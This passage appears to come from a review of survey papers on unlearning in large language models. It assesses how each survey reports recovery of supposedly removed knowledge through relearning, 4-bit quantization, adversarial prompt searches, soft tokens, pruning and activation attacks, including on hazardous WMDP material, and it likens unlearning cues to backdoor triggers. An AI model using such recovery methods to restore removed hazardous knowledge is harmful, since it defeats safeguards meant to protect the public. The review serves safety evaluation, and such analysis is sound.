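Improving gradient ascent's Low rating for utility can undermine its High rating for forgetting, although the table suggests that only utility is left to fix. The usual fix, which Geng and colleagues describe, is a retain term that trains the model on other data or keeps its answers close to the original model's. Adding this term removes the protection against compression, and Deeb and Roger recovered most of the unlearned knowledge after gradient ascent with such a term. The survey's own quantization figures also come from methods of this kind. Stopping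 early to limit the damage to utility does not solve the problem either, since Hu and colleagues' attack worked best after light unlearning.

Other surveys are less likely to lead readers into this mistake. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) warned that gradient ascent can make a model lose its understanding of language, and that unlearning many samples at once substantially degrades the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that gradient ascent changes a model's outputs but leaves its internal representations largely intact, which is nearly the opposite of what Geng et al. conclude.

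### Locate-then-unlearn methods

The rating for locate-then-unlearn methods may influence more readers, because this is the only family that Geng and colleagues rate High for both utility and forgetting. These methods first look for the parts of a model that matter most for the unwanted knowledge, then change only those. DEPN, for example, looks for neurons that contribute to leaks of private information. It raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in about 20 steps and adds up how strongly the probability of the private text responds. WAGLE scores individual weights instead:

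$$S_i \propto g^f_i\left(w_i - \frac{g^r_i}{\gamma}\right).$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight, and $g^f_i$ and $g^r_i$ are the rates at which the errors on the forget set and the retain set change as $w_i$ changes. The product $g^f_i w_i$ estimates how much the weight affects the error on the forget set. The term with $g^r_i$ corrects for the effect on the retain set, and $\gamma$ controls the size of the correction.

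Both scores measure what a neuron or weight contributes to the model's present behaviour, but they do not show whether the model holds the same knowledge in other parts that fine-tuning could bring into use. Geng and colleagues explain the scores in detail but report no recovery test for DEPN or WAGLE. They concede in the February version's future directions that locate-then-unlearn methods lack a rigorous theoretical foundation.

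Some evidence supports the family. Geng and colleagues include Hong and colleagues' work in it, and destroying concept vectors did make models less susceptible to adversarial prompts. The "seemingly irreversible" forgetting that Xu and colleagues later achieved with WAGLE also supports the family. They also ran that test at a lower learning rate, where forget accuracy fell to 37.8% and fine-tuning on half the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. But even this gentler run lowered accuracy on the retain set by 9.6 points, which hardly justifies a High rating for utility, and the attacker had no forget data in either run. These results make the family worth pursuing, but they don't support a High rating in both columns.

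### A count of adversarial evaluations

Geng and colleagues also compare their survey with four earlier ones, and one column of the comparison counts "adversarial evaluations". The count is zero for Si and colleagues, Yi Xu, and Zheyuan Liu and colleagues, five for Sijia Liu and colleagues, and seven for Geng and colleagues' own survey. This is the first survey comparison among those discussed so far to treat recovery as something a survey should cover. It is broadly right, since only Sijia Liu and colleagues, of the four, had made adversarial testing a central demand.

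The exact numbers are less meaningful. The table doesn't list the evaluations it counts, and counting from Geng and colleagues' own evaluation section can give eight instead of seven, depending on whether paraphrasing and translation count separately. Yi Xu gets zero despite listing two measures of how quickly an unlearned model relearns, one of which includes the control that most later experiments lacked. The comparison also leaves out *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* and the survey by Qu and colleagues, who had tested an unlearned model themselves.

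Even an accurate count would measure only how many kinds of test a survey mentions. Sijia Liu and colleagues mention five kinds but give no recovery figures. Geng and colleagues mention seven, including relearning. They rate gradient ascent High, although they cite a paper in which relearning restored knowledge after gradient ascent.

The rest of the survey doesn't correct the impression that the ratings give. In both versions, the abstract presents unlearning as a "principled approach" to removing the influence of unwanted data while preserving utility, and doesn't mention recovery. The future directions are formal guarantees, models that handle images as well as text, and complex requests such as forgetting everything about a person or an organisation. Formal guarantees are the most relevant to recovery. Geng and colleagues admit that existing methods often lack any guarantee of effectiveness,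 but they don't connect this with the attacks described a page earlier, and the conclusion doesn't mention those attacks either. Someone who reads only the abstract, the ratings table and the conclusion will see gradient ascent recommended for robust forgetting and won't learn that it has been reversed.

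## Ren et al. (2025) and the distinction between removal and suppression

In their June 2025 survey, Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what their designers want to achieve, whereas earlier surveys grouped them by technique. They call a method removal-intended if it is meant to take knowledge out of the model, and suppression-intended if it is meant only to keep the knowledge out of the answers. Gradient ascent and its variants belong to the removal-intended group.

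In Section 7, Ren et al. then consider whether methods intended for removal remove anything. They conclude that gradient ascent mainly trains a model to treat forget data as a cue to answer as if it were ignorant. The abstract also warns that many removal methods may work like suppression. None of the earlier surveys' abstracts gives a comparable warning.

### Attacks through prompts and fine-tuning

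The survey's argument starts with adversarial prompts, which it says Yuan and colleagues used to recover 54% of the unlearned knowledge. Their introduction gives that figure, but both it and the 55.2% in their abstract probably include answers that the model gave without any attack. The attack itself added at most 15.25 percentage points.

The attack by Yuan and colleagues also needed more than chat access. It didn't use the unlearned model's weights, but the search for effective strings used gradients from the original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. If a developer publishes neither version of a model, an attacker can't run this search, and the 54% figure is of little use for estimating the risk.

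The survey also cites Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, for recovery from part of a question. The main test in that paper is a search for the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes a model produce a text $y$ exactly. The compression ratio is

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where the bars count tokens. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt is shorter than the text, so the model has probably stored some of it. In one example, a hidden instruction told Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotations, and the model refused to give one. A few optimised tokens brought back a whole quotation despite the instruction. The test has a useful safeguard against false positives, since texts posted online after the model's training had low ratios.

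Fine-tuning is the other form of attack in the survey's argument, and the relearning experiments support that part of the argument well. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests on hazardous knowledge, a model scored an average of 1.27 out of 10 after unlearning by gradient ascent with LoRA, and relearning on public text raised the score to 6.2.

Ren and colleagues balance these attacks with Chen and colleagues' finding that soft tokens can extract answers a model never learned. By including it, they warn readers that a successful extraction may not be evidence of retained knowledge.

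### Forget data that remain distinguishable

The explanation of gradient ascent as a learned cue comes largely from an earlier paper by the survey's lead author. In *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) divided TOFU into three parts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Mistral on two parts and kept the third unseen. They then unlearned one of the two learned parts using NPO and gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with a retain term.

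If unlearning had worked, the models should have processed the forgotten questions like the unseen ones. The researchers reduced the models' internal representations to two dimensions and plotted them. Before unlearning, all three groups overlapped. Afterwards, the forgotten questions lay far from both of the others, so the models were processing them as a separate class. The models reproduced less of the forgotten answers when the groups were further apart, though this comparison has only four data points (two models, each with two methods).

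They then joined a forgotten question to an ordinary one, as in "Where is Eiffel Tower? And who is the author of Watermelon on the Moon?" As the cue explanation predicts, the representation of the combined prompt moved towards the forgotten group, and the models answered the ordinary questions less well. However, two questions at once may be harder for any model, and the experiment compared prompts with and without the forgotten question, not the unlearned model with a retrained one.

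The plots are good evidence that these models differ from the retrained reference, which would not be expected to separate forgotten questions from unseen ones. They are much weaker evidence that the models still contain the answers. A model could respond differently to every question about an author even if its weights contained nothing about the author's date of birth. Deeb and Roger's results on invented birth dates suggest that this can happen with facts learned by fine-tuning, which is how models learn all the facts in TOFU.

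The survey has better support on this point from Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They studied knowledge from pretraining, using ten well-known concepts for each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. Part of each layer works like a store of vectors. For a given prompt, the model computes a coefficient for every vector and adds the vectors up in those proportions. Unlearning could change the vectors, the coefficients or the attention mechanism, which moves information between words. The researchers restored each of these in turn to its original state and measured

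$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance from the original's output after restoring}}{\text{distance from the original's output before restoring}},$$

so that 1 means a full return to the original model's behaviour. Restoring the vectors gave scores below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together gave a peak above 0.9.

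Unlearning had therefore hardly changed the stored vectors but had changed how the model uses them. The high scores for coefficients are harder to interpret than the near-zero score for the vectors, because the coefficients come from the original model's response to the same question and may carry the answer with them. Even a model that never knew the concept has vectors for ordinary words, and it might produce the right words if someone supplied the right coefficients.

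### How far the cue explanation reaches

The survey concludes that the knowledge remains in the model and that a cue in the prompt switches it off. The relearning and pruning experiments support the first claim for many methods. The evidence for the second is narrower, and one of the papers the survey cites for it contains evidence both for and against it.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, also paired questions from TOFU, one about a forgotten author and one about an author the model should still know. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden prompts, let both questions through in the researchers' example. These results fit the cue explanation, but those for gradient ascent didn't. The gradient ascent model's answers about retained authors were about as good in pairs as alone, which Thaker and colleagues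 call "remarkably stable", though they were worse than the other methods' answers to single questions.

The disagreement may come from the settings. Thaker and colleagues ran gradient ascent for a single pass through the data, which may have been too little to create a cue, whereas Ren, Dai and colleagues tested variants with a retain term. Unlike plain gradient ascent, a retain term rewards a model for telling forget data from other data, because the model has to fail on the forget data and succeed on the rest. The cue explanation doesn't account for Yi-6B's temporary loss of school mathematics after gradient ascent, since those problems contained no forgotten text.

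The evidence of a cue is stronger for RMU, which Ren, Dai and colleagues count as a suppression method. Thaker and colleagues took ordinary multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP forget data. The original model's accuracy generally rose, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out, but the RMU model's overall accuracy fell by 28%. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) likens this weakness to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave when a trigger word appears. The paper argues that ordinary unlearning creates such triggers by accident, and extends the idea to methods based on preference optimisation.

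A later experiment measures how much knowledge remains, without assuming that a method either removes or suppresses it. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, run the original model on a question and its correct answer, but replace the activations at one layer with those of another model. If the other model lacks the knowledge, the answer becomes less probable. Let $\Delta_{ref}$ be the drop in log-probability with activations from the retrained reference and $\Delta_{unl}$ the drop with activations from the unlearned model. The erased share at that layer is

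$$\min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{\Delta_{unl}}{\Delta_{ref}}\right)\right).$$

The score is an average over layers and questions, with more weight on layers that hold more of the knowledge. It ranges from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased as much as in the reference). Dividing by the reference helps prevent false positives. A model that had never seen half of the forget set scored about 0.5, as expected. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models trained with the forget set from models trained without it.

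| Method | What it does with forget data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss | 0.515 |
| NPO | Lowers the probability of the answers | 0.619 |
| SimNPO | The same, without the original model as a reference | 0.739 |
| RMU | Pushes activations towards a random vector | 0.667 |
| IdkNLL | Trains "I don't know" answers | 0.251 |
| IdkDPO | Trains a preference for "I don't know" answers | 0.686 |
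| AltPO | Trains plausible alternative answers | 0.816 |
| UNDIAL | Trains on the model's own adjusted predictions | 0.871 |

Most of these models fall between removal and suppression. The result also depends on the settings, since a higher learning rate raised NPO's score by 0.199, to about 0.82, which is past the boundary. So a method that the survey would describe as acting on a cue can come close to the reference internally. These results appeared almost a year after the survey and cover only TOFU and a model with one billion weights, and the score doesn't separate erasure from damage that goes beyond it. The evidence available in June 2025 gave Ren and colleagues good grounds to say that gradient ascent with a retain term often suppresses knowledge, sometimes through a cue, but it wasn't enough to make this a general account of how gradient ascent works.

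### A label that describes the aim

The survey applies the label "removal-intended" to methods that it says probably don't remove knowledge. The label is accurate because it describes an intention, which determines the right test. A developer who promises removal should compare the result with a retrained reference model, while one who promises only suppression can test the model's answers. *Position* (2026), a later paper with the same short title as Thaker and colleagues', similarly argues that different intentions need different baselines. It proposes reserving the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of training data, which excludes making a particular string less likely.

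But a reader choosing a method wants to know what it achieves, and its intended effect is a poor guide to that. In Lee, Kim and Jo's results, RMU erased more than gradient difference or NPO at the chosen settings, although it is the only one of the three not intended to remove knowledge. The survey could have added a column with recovery test results for each method. Without it, someone who consults only the taxonomy can easily assume that "removal-intended" methods do remove knowledge.

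Its descriptions of individual methods add to this risk because they come before Section 7 and present gradient ascent favorably. Success on a benchmark can't justify calling a method removal. Of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that Thaker and colleagues examined, 82% relied on separate forget and retain questions. To show how easy such tests are to pass, they built a filter for TOFU that looks for the forgotten authors' names and replaces any answer involving them with a refusal. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and left every retain answer correct, without removing any of the model's knowledge.

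The survey gives recovery by quantization one sentence, two sections after it discusses whether removal works, although Zhang and colleagues' results had been public for eight months. It doesn't list in-context reintroduction as a recovery route, though Shumailov and colleagues had described it a year earlier. These gaps matter most for the survey's practical conclusion that suppression can be sufficient in many deployments.

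### Whether suppression is enough

This conclusion is strongest when a company runs the model on its own servers and wants to keep certain answers from the public. Users see only the answers, and attacks without access to the weights have recovered little in some tests. Suppression can also do less damage to related knowledge. Thaker and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect hazardous questions and tested it on held-out questions. It lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.7%, about as far as RMU did, while accuracy on ordinary virology questions stayed at 49.4%, compared with 25.9% for RMU. The classifier was much less effective on cybersecurity, and it worked only when trained on questions from the benchmark; training on the WMDP texts gave random results. The survey leaves out in-context reintroduction, which would support its case because it makes filters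 necessary even after perfect removal.

Ren, Dai and colleagues had already built a method on this principle. Their GRUN leaves the model's weights alone and changes an activation $h$ to

$$h + g(h)\,\phi(h),$$

where $\phi$ is a small learned correction and $g$ a gate that is close to 1 for forget data and close to 0 for everything else. The added parts amount to less than 0.05% of the model's size, and training takes over 95% less time than the methods it replaces. The design treats the cue as a feature and makes it explicit, which limits the harm to other answers.

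Anyone who holds the weights can undo suppression by setting $g$ to zero, which restores the original model. Suppression is therefore a weak safeguard for a model that a developer releases for download or lets customers fine-tune. It may also fail a person who has asked for their records to be deleted, since a leak of the weights would expose those records.

A company that keeps its weights private can still accidentally undo the effect of gradient ascent with a retain term if it later quantizes the model to 4 bits. The company would have to repeat its tests on the quantized model before relying on it, and the survey's single sentence on quantization does little to convey how important this is.

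## Qiu et al. (2025) and Lizzo and Heck (2026) on recovery as an evaluation topic and future work

Ren and colleagues stated their doubts about removal in their abstract. Four months later, Qiu and colleagues cited much of the same evidence but spread it across sections on metrics, challenges and future research. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) is a shorter survey organized in a similar way. It also compares Lizzo and Heck's own method with others. Neither group denies that unlearned knowledge can return, but neither mentions it when discussing the common methods, so someone who reads only those passages to choose a method won't learn about it.

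### Recovery as a class of metric

Qiu and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as a model that no longer memorises the forget set and preserves everything else. They don't use a retrained model as the reference because training one is generally infeasible, so their definition depends on how a tester detects memorisation. They sort the available metrics into four classes: knowledge memorisation, model utility, robustness and efficiency, and recovery falls under robustness.

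This makes recovery look like a secondary property, comparable to running time. By the survey's own definition, a model with an excellent memorisation score and a poor robustness score may not have forgotten at all, yet it appears to have forgotten well but not robustly. Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's biology score with ten harmless texts, which means that the model still held the knowledge, so their finding is about memorisation. Qiu and colleagues come close to this view in their background section, where they call data extraction attacks a critical tool for assessing what a model has memorised.

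The robustness subsection itself is frank. Qiu and colleagues write that many methods only suppress knowledge, and that a model can quickly regain a significant part of it "from sparse cues". In the version dated 30 October 2025, the subsection ends with its strongest claim: Doshi and Stickland found that fine-tuning on an entirely benign dataset can bring performance back to roughly its level before unlearning. The revised version also cites Deeb and Roger but leaves out their figure of 88%. (At least one text copy of the revision breaks off before the end of the subsection's last sentence, which may be a fault in the copy.)

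Qiu et al. (2025) give no recovery figures, although scores from before unlearning, after unlearning and after an attack had been published a year earlier.

The rest of the evidence is scattered.

| Point about recovery | Where it appears in the survey |
|---|---|
| Switching off an added module brings back the original model | Methods, under new structures |
| Multiple-choice questions can serve as an attack | Evaluation, under task formats |
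| Relearning restores knowledge | Evaluation, under robustness |
| Very strong attacks can force a model to produce any text | Challenges, under definitions |
| Unlearning in one language may not carry over to others | Challenges, under effects |
| Quantization can reactivate knowledge | Challenges, under practical use |
| Defences against recovery | Future directions, fourth of five |

It makes sense to cover relearning under evaluation, because it is a test. Qiu and colleagues' placement of quantization is harder to defend. They mention it after the gap between small experiments and large deployed models, and call it a "key scalability challenge". But 4-bit storage undoes unlearning because unlearning changes the weights only slightly, whatever the size of the model. A developer with a small model could skip a passage on scale and then lose the unlearning by compressing the model to fit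 on a laptop.

The paper that discovered the quantization problem also appears in the methods section. Its defence, SURE, is listed in a table of ways to choose which weights to update, but the entry gives only the formula for the gradient of the forget loss. Neither the table nor the surrounding text explains that SURE was developed because quantization undid ordinary unlearning.

The first row of the table above is a better model for reporting recovery. Qiu and colleagues describe EUL and GRUN and warn in the same passage that deactivating the added module recovers the unlearned content, so a reader considering EUL learns of the danger while reading about the method. Si and colleagues missed this danger in 2023, and it was not visible from the ticks in Zheyuan Liu and colleagues' table. Qiu and colleagues give no such warning in their passages on gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, where they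 discuss damage to other abilities and, for RMU, its limited effect in deeper layers.

### What the tables count

The survey's tables are its most practical part. They list 18 benchmarks and the papers that used each one, including 31 for TOFU and 17 for WMDP. They also list metrics of memorisation and utility with the papers that used them, including 47 for ROUGE, a word-overlap score.

Qiu and colleagues give no such list for relearning. They write that researchers use it frequently, but a reader can't check this or find the papers. A count would show how many of the methods in the survey have been tested for recovery. If 47 papers report ROUGE and five report relearning, most published claims of forgetting are based only on direct questions.

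The lists of users also obscure what some of the papers found. Four of the 17 entries for WMDP are Łucki and colleagues, Deeb and Roger, Doshi and Stickland, and a paper by Che and colleagues on tampering with models. All four tested whether existing safeguards or unlearning would hold. The table doesn't distinguish them from papers that used WMDP to show that a new method worked.

Another table compares types of test data but lists only their advantages. One is that fine-tuning a model on the data before unlearning, as in TOFU, ensures that the original model knows the material. Deeb and Roger's experiments suggest that facts learned this way may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, but the table omits this drawback.

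Geng and colleagues compared surveys by the number of adversarial evaluations each covered. Qiu and colleagues include Geng and colleagues' survey in their own comparison but do not use this measure. They contrast that survey with theirs by how each classifies methods and how closely each analyses datasets and metrics.

### How consistent the relearning evidence is

Qiu et al. (2025) write that "empirical studies consistently demonstrate" that relearning degrades unlearning. They are right about the direction of the effect, but they use "relearning" for two different things. One is fine-tuning on a little forget data or related text. The other is in-context relearning, their term for putting book summaries or background information into the prompt.

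When knowledge returns after such a prompt, the prompt itself may have supplied it. Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that even a perfectly unlearned model would use removed knowledge if the context supplied it, but the revised survey does not cite their paper. Without that argument, a reader will assume that the unlearning method failed whenever in-context relearning succeeds, and may look for a better method when the problem calls for a filter.

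Fine-tuning results also need careful interpretation. Feng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can teach a model the knowledge it seems to recover. They also found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when its data resemble the unlearning data in format, so an efficient attack may depend on knowing how the developer did the unlearning. A tester inside the company would know this, but someone outside who downloads the model may not. Qiu and colleagues don't cite Feng and colleagues' paper, which had been public for four months in October 2025.

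They do report the other main objection to recovery claims. Their section on challenges says that weak attacks may miss memorised content while overly strong ones can force a model to generate arbitrary text, and cites Chen and colleagues' work on soft tokens for this. Of the surveys discussed so far, only theirs and Ren and colleagues' give this warning. But it comes a page or more after the relearning evidence, and nothing in the robustness subsection prepares a reader for it.

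The revised references also omit Hu and colleagues, whose relearning experiments are among the best controlled, and *BLUR* (2025), the benchmark that several of them built afterwards. For *BLUR*, they fine-tuned unlearned models on auxiliary text that doesn't contain the answers to the test questions. Every benign dataset they used reversed the unlearning to some extent, and the effect was larger when the text overlapped more with the forget set. They stress that this can happen by accident when someone adapts an unlearned model to an ordinary task.

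### Lizzo and Heck on their own method

Lizzo and Heck describe BLUR at some length in their section on evaluation, mainly as a benchmark for questions that mix forbidden and permitted knowledge, such as one about Botox as a treatment for migraine. They mention that it includes relearning datasets and report that existing methods "often degrade sharply under these conditions". They don't say that benign fine-tuning partly reversed the unlearning in every case.

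Lizzo and Heck compare methods on TOFU but do not test recovery. They plot model utility against forget quality for forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the invented authors. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and two other older methods fail at every size. NPO passes at every size but loses much of its utility as the forget set grows. Their own method, UNLEARN, passes at every size and keeps utility close to the original model's.

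UNLEARN looks for the part of the weights that carries a task. It starts from random weights and trains one layer at a time while the others stay frozen, which gives a set of matrices for the task to be forgotten. A plain subtraction of these from the model would also harm similar tasks, so the method first takes out whatever they share with other tasks. Let $u_k$ be a singular vector of these matrices (one of their main directions) and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ the singular vectors for the other tasks. The method replaces $u_k$ with

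$$u_k - \sum_j \frac{u_k\cdot v_j}{\|v_j\|^2}\,v_j.$$

If the direction to forget is (3, 4) and the direction to keep is (1, 0), UNLEARN subtracts the shared part, (3, 0), and removes only the remaining (0, 4) from the model. This explains why it preserves utility so well, but it also means that the shared part stays in the weights by design. An obvious test is whether a short round of fine-tuning could rebuild the removed part from the shared part, but Lizzo and Heck report no relearning, compression or jailbreak test of UNLEARN.

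They base their claim of success on forget quality and take a p-value above 0.1 as a sign of strong forgetting. They describe the test as a comparison with the original model instead of the retrained reference, the same mistake Geng and colleagues make. The plotted scores presumably come from the correct test, in which case the mistake affects only the explanation.

The phrase "statistically significant forgetting" is misleading even so. A p-value above 0.1 means that the test did not find a significant difference between the two models, and a test can fail to find a difference because it has too little data. TOFU uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap $D$ between two cumulative distributions. With $n$ questions per model, the gap is significant at the 0.1 level only if, approximately,

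$$D > 1.22\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

The smallest forget set covers two authors with 40 questions, so an unlearned model passes unless the gap exceeds about 0.27. With 400 questions, the limit falls to about 0.09. UNLEARN and NPO also passed this harder version. But matching outputs can't establish that knowledge was removed, as Lee and colleagues showed with a formerly bilingual model.

Lizzo and Heck also mention earlier tests of UNLEARN on whole tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A lower GSM8K score is also ambiguous, since Yi-6B lost the same ability after gradient ascent but later regained it.

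### Claims of success and the evidence on the same methods

Lizzo and Heck write that fine-tuning on substitute labels in Who's Harry Potter "effectively erases the original text associations". In the same sentence they say that it suppresses recall "when prompted", which is more accurate. Lynch and colleagues, whom Lizzo and Heck don't cite, had shown almost two years earlier that the unlearned model answered trivia questions about as well as the original.

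A few pages later, Lizzo and Heck criticise prompt-level methods because the model "still encodes the forgotten knowledge", which fine-tuning or adversarial prompts might recover. The same is true of the Harry Potter model, but they group it with methods that change the weights and, like the surveys of 2023 and 2024, associate changing the weights with removing knowledge.

For NPO they write that passing the TOFU test indicates "effective removal of targeted author knowledge". On the same benchmark, however, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that NPO leaked more than the retrained reference under repeated sampling. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), NPO and two related methods generally withstood relearning on forget data better than RMU and methods that train a model to refuse. Such relearning still weakened all of these methods, and it did more damage than fine-tuning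 on unrelated data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* attributes NPO's weakness against relearning to the narrow region of weights that Fan and colleagues' defence tries to widen.

Qiu and colleagues make fewer claims of this kind. They describe the Harry Potter method without saying whether it worked. They do call gradient ascent, NPO and training on substitute answers "simple and effective" before discussing how these methods harm the model's other abilities. They also write that splitting the training data into separate shards gives verifiable guarantees, because a developer can retrain from a checkpoint that was never trained on the forget set.

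| Method | Claim | Recovery evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | Lizzo and Heck: "effectively erases" text associations | Trivia scores roughly level with the original |
| NPO on TOFU | Lizzo and Heck: "effective removal" | Leaks more than the reference when sampled repeatedly |
| UNLEARN | Lizzo and Heck: forgetting with almost no loss of utility | They report no recovery test |
| Gradient ascent and NPO | Qiu and colleagues: "simple and effective" | Brief relearning restores much of the knowledge |
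| Sharded training | Qiu and colleagues: verifiable guarantees | Sound for data that enter only during sharded training |

For most of these methods, the guarantee in the last row does not cover the pretraining data. Qiu and colleagues describe them as starting from a pretrained general model and splitting only the data for further training into shards. If the same text was also in the pretraining data, retraining a shard does not remove what the model learned from it during pretraining.

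### Adversarial relearning as an open problem

Lizzo and Heck end the list of open problems in their abstract with "robustness against adversarial relearning." Qiu and colleagues don't mention robustness in their October 2025 abstract, and they mention it only once in the revised abstract, as a type of metric.

The abstract refers to a single paragraph at the end of Lizzo and Heck's section on challenges, where they write that forgotten information may return through fine-tuning, prompt engineering or adversarial extraction. Both papers they cite in support concern models that handle images as well as text. One exploited traces left in the model's internal representations, and the other added small disturbances to get around the forgetting. Of the main recovery experiments on text-only models, Lizzo and Heck cite only BLUR, although these experiments are closer to their subject and most had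 been public for more than a year.

Elsewhere in the same section they note that behavioural tests can't ensure that forgotten data are unrecoverable, that methods that need little compute often leave traces of the knowledge, and that unlearning in one language generally doesn't carry over to others. With the paragraph on relearning, the section covers recovery through fine-tuning, prompts and, for image models, internal representations. It gives no recovery figures and omits in-context reintroduction and quantization, although the quantization result was fifteen months old by then.

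The word "adversarial" also narrows the problem to deliberate recovery. Removed knowledge can also return when an operator compresses a model to save memory or a customer fine-tunes one on harmless text, so a company with no obvious enemies might wrongly think the problem doesn't concern it.

By 2025, several groups had tested whether common unlearning methods withstand relearning, and had undone much of the methods' effect. Recovery is still an open problem in the sense that nobody has a reliable defence. Qiu and colleagues use the heading "Robust Unlearning" in this sense when they write of the "observed fragility" of unlearning and call for removal that persists. But when the test results appear under a heading for future work, a reader can easily think that researchers have yet to examine the question.

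### What a quick reading leaves out

A developer who reads only the abstract, tables and conclusion of Qiu and colleagues' survey will find a good list of benchmarks and metrics. The conclusion calls the field young and lists unsolved problems in defining unlearning, testing it, understanding its effects on a model and putting it into practice. Recovery would fit under any of these, but the conclusion doesn't mention recovery, relearning or quantization. Suppose the developer picks gradient ascent with a retain term, tests it on TOFU with ROUGE, gets a good score and stores the model in 4 bits. The tables support every step except the last, and the survey's warning about quantization is in a paragraph on scale that the developer hasn't read.

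Qiu et al.'s tables don't rate any method as robust, unlike those of Geng and colleagues. Lizzo and Heck's survey has no tables. Its main summary of results is the TOFU plot, where NPO counts as having forgotten and UNLEARN as having forgotten with almost no loss of model utility. A reader who skims the survey will see relearning listed as future work in the abstract, then two methods that seem to have succeeded already. The conclusion doesn't correct this impression. Lizzo and Heck write there that most methods involve trade-offs with robustness, but when they list the persistent challenges again, they include guarantees, boundaries, efficiency, languages and modalities, and omit adversarial relearning.

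## Shankar et al. and Xu et al. (2026) on what recovery tests allow a survey to claim

Two surveys from 2026 build their assessment of unlearning around recovery, which most 2025 surveys treated as one topic among several. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues released in July, examines which attackers a method can keep out. In September, Xu and colleagues examined what a tester may conclude when an unlearned model passes a test.

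### Matching defences to attackers

Shankar and colleagues describe unlearning as a corrective control, a safeguard that an operator adds after a model has learned something unwanted. They distinguish three levels of success. With behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the unwanted answers to ordinary prompts. Representation-level attenuation weakens the knowledge inside the model but leaves some of it. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to the retrained reference, both in its answers and internally.

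They then ask which level each threat requires. Some attackers can only send prompts. Others also know the model's architecture or the unlearning method the developer used, and the most capable have the weights.

| Unwanted material | Access the attacker needs | Minimum defence |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted text | Prompts only | Behavioural suppression |
| False associations | Prompts only (ordinary use) | Representation-level attenuation |
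| Personal data | Partial knowledge of the model | Representation-level attenuation |
| Hazardous knowledge | Anything from prompts to the weights | True forgetting |
| Hidden triggers planted in the training data | The equivalent of full access | True forgetting |

Shankar and colleagues open their conclusion with "Behavioral suppression is not security." They find that no method they review reliably achieves true forgetting, and they say they therefore have no adequate method to recommend for hazardous knowledge or planted triggers. In the abstract, they report the same finding and add that current benchmarks can't rule out recovery through relearning, jailbreaks or soft prompts.

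True forgetting, the top level, is weaker than they suggest. They write that it holds against every class of attacker, including those with the weights. But an attacker with the weights can fine-tune a model on virology papers it has never seen, and Shumailov and colleagues' argument about context also applies to a retrained model. True forgetting only ensures that the attacker has to supply the knowledge. The entry for personal data is also lenient, because the survey's definition of attenuation allows partial recovery, which may not satisfy someone who has asked a company to delete their address.

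### Recovery figures from a single paper

Nearly all of the recovery figures in Shankar and colleagues' survey come from Łucki and colleagues. One attack removed a direction from the model's activations, much like the test that Geng and colleagues describe, and raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Shankar and colleagues give both numbers but omit the score after unlearning and before the attack, which was below 30% for every method that Łucki and colleagues tested. Shankar and colleagues also report that ten unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities.

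The survey overstates the pruning result when it says that between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights "carry the entire unlearning effect". Deleting those weights restored about 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed and 31% of what NPO had removed. If they carried the entire effect, deleting them should have restored all the lost accuracy, unless the deletion itself did damage. The result is still good evidence of suppression, but it doesn't show that those weights account for all of the unlearning.

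The survey gives no figures for relearning on TOFU or MUSE and doesn't discuss quantization as a route of recovery. It cites *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* for the general finding that relearning works, but elsewhere describes that earlier survey as not examining robustness. The citation numbers for the surveys by Si and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues also lead to the wrong papers in the reference list, so a reader may not find the evidence for a claim.

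A language model's probabilities for the next token always add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer must raise others, which may include paraphrases of it. Suppose a model gives "1948" a probability of 0.90, "forty-eight" 0.04 and everything else 0.06. If unlearning reduces the first to zero and leaves the relative odds of the rest alone, "forty-eight" rises to 0.40, and a test that looks only for "1948" will miss it. Shankar and colleagues call this a mathematical consequence of the way models compute probabilities. But the arithmetic doesn't show that a paraphrase must become more likely. The probabilities of a model retrained without the fact also add up to 1, and nothing in its training favours the right year in any wording.

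The survey presents soft prompts as a way to recover hidden knowledge but includes no warning about false positives. Chen and colleagues had shown a year earlier that soft tokens can make a model produce random strings.

### Advice that the evidence doesn't support

Shankar et al. make their most permissive recommendation about copyright. They write that a company facing only prompt-based extraction of copyrighted text "can rely on behavioral suppression and standard gradient ascent methods". But a few pages earlier they write that suppression fails against a determined attacker who searches systematically for prompts, and a publisher preparing a lawsuit could well be such an attacker.

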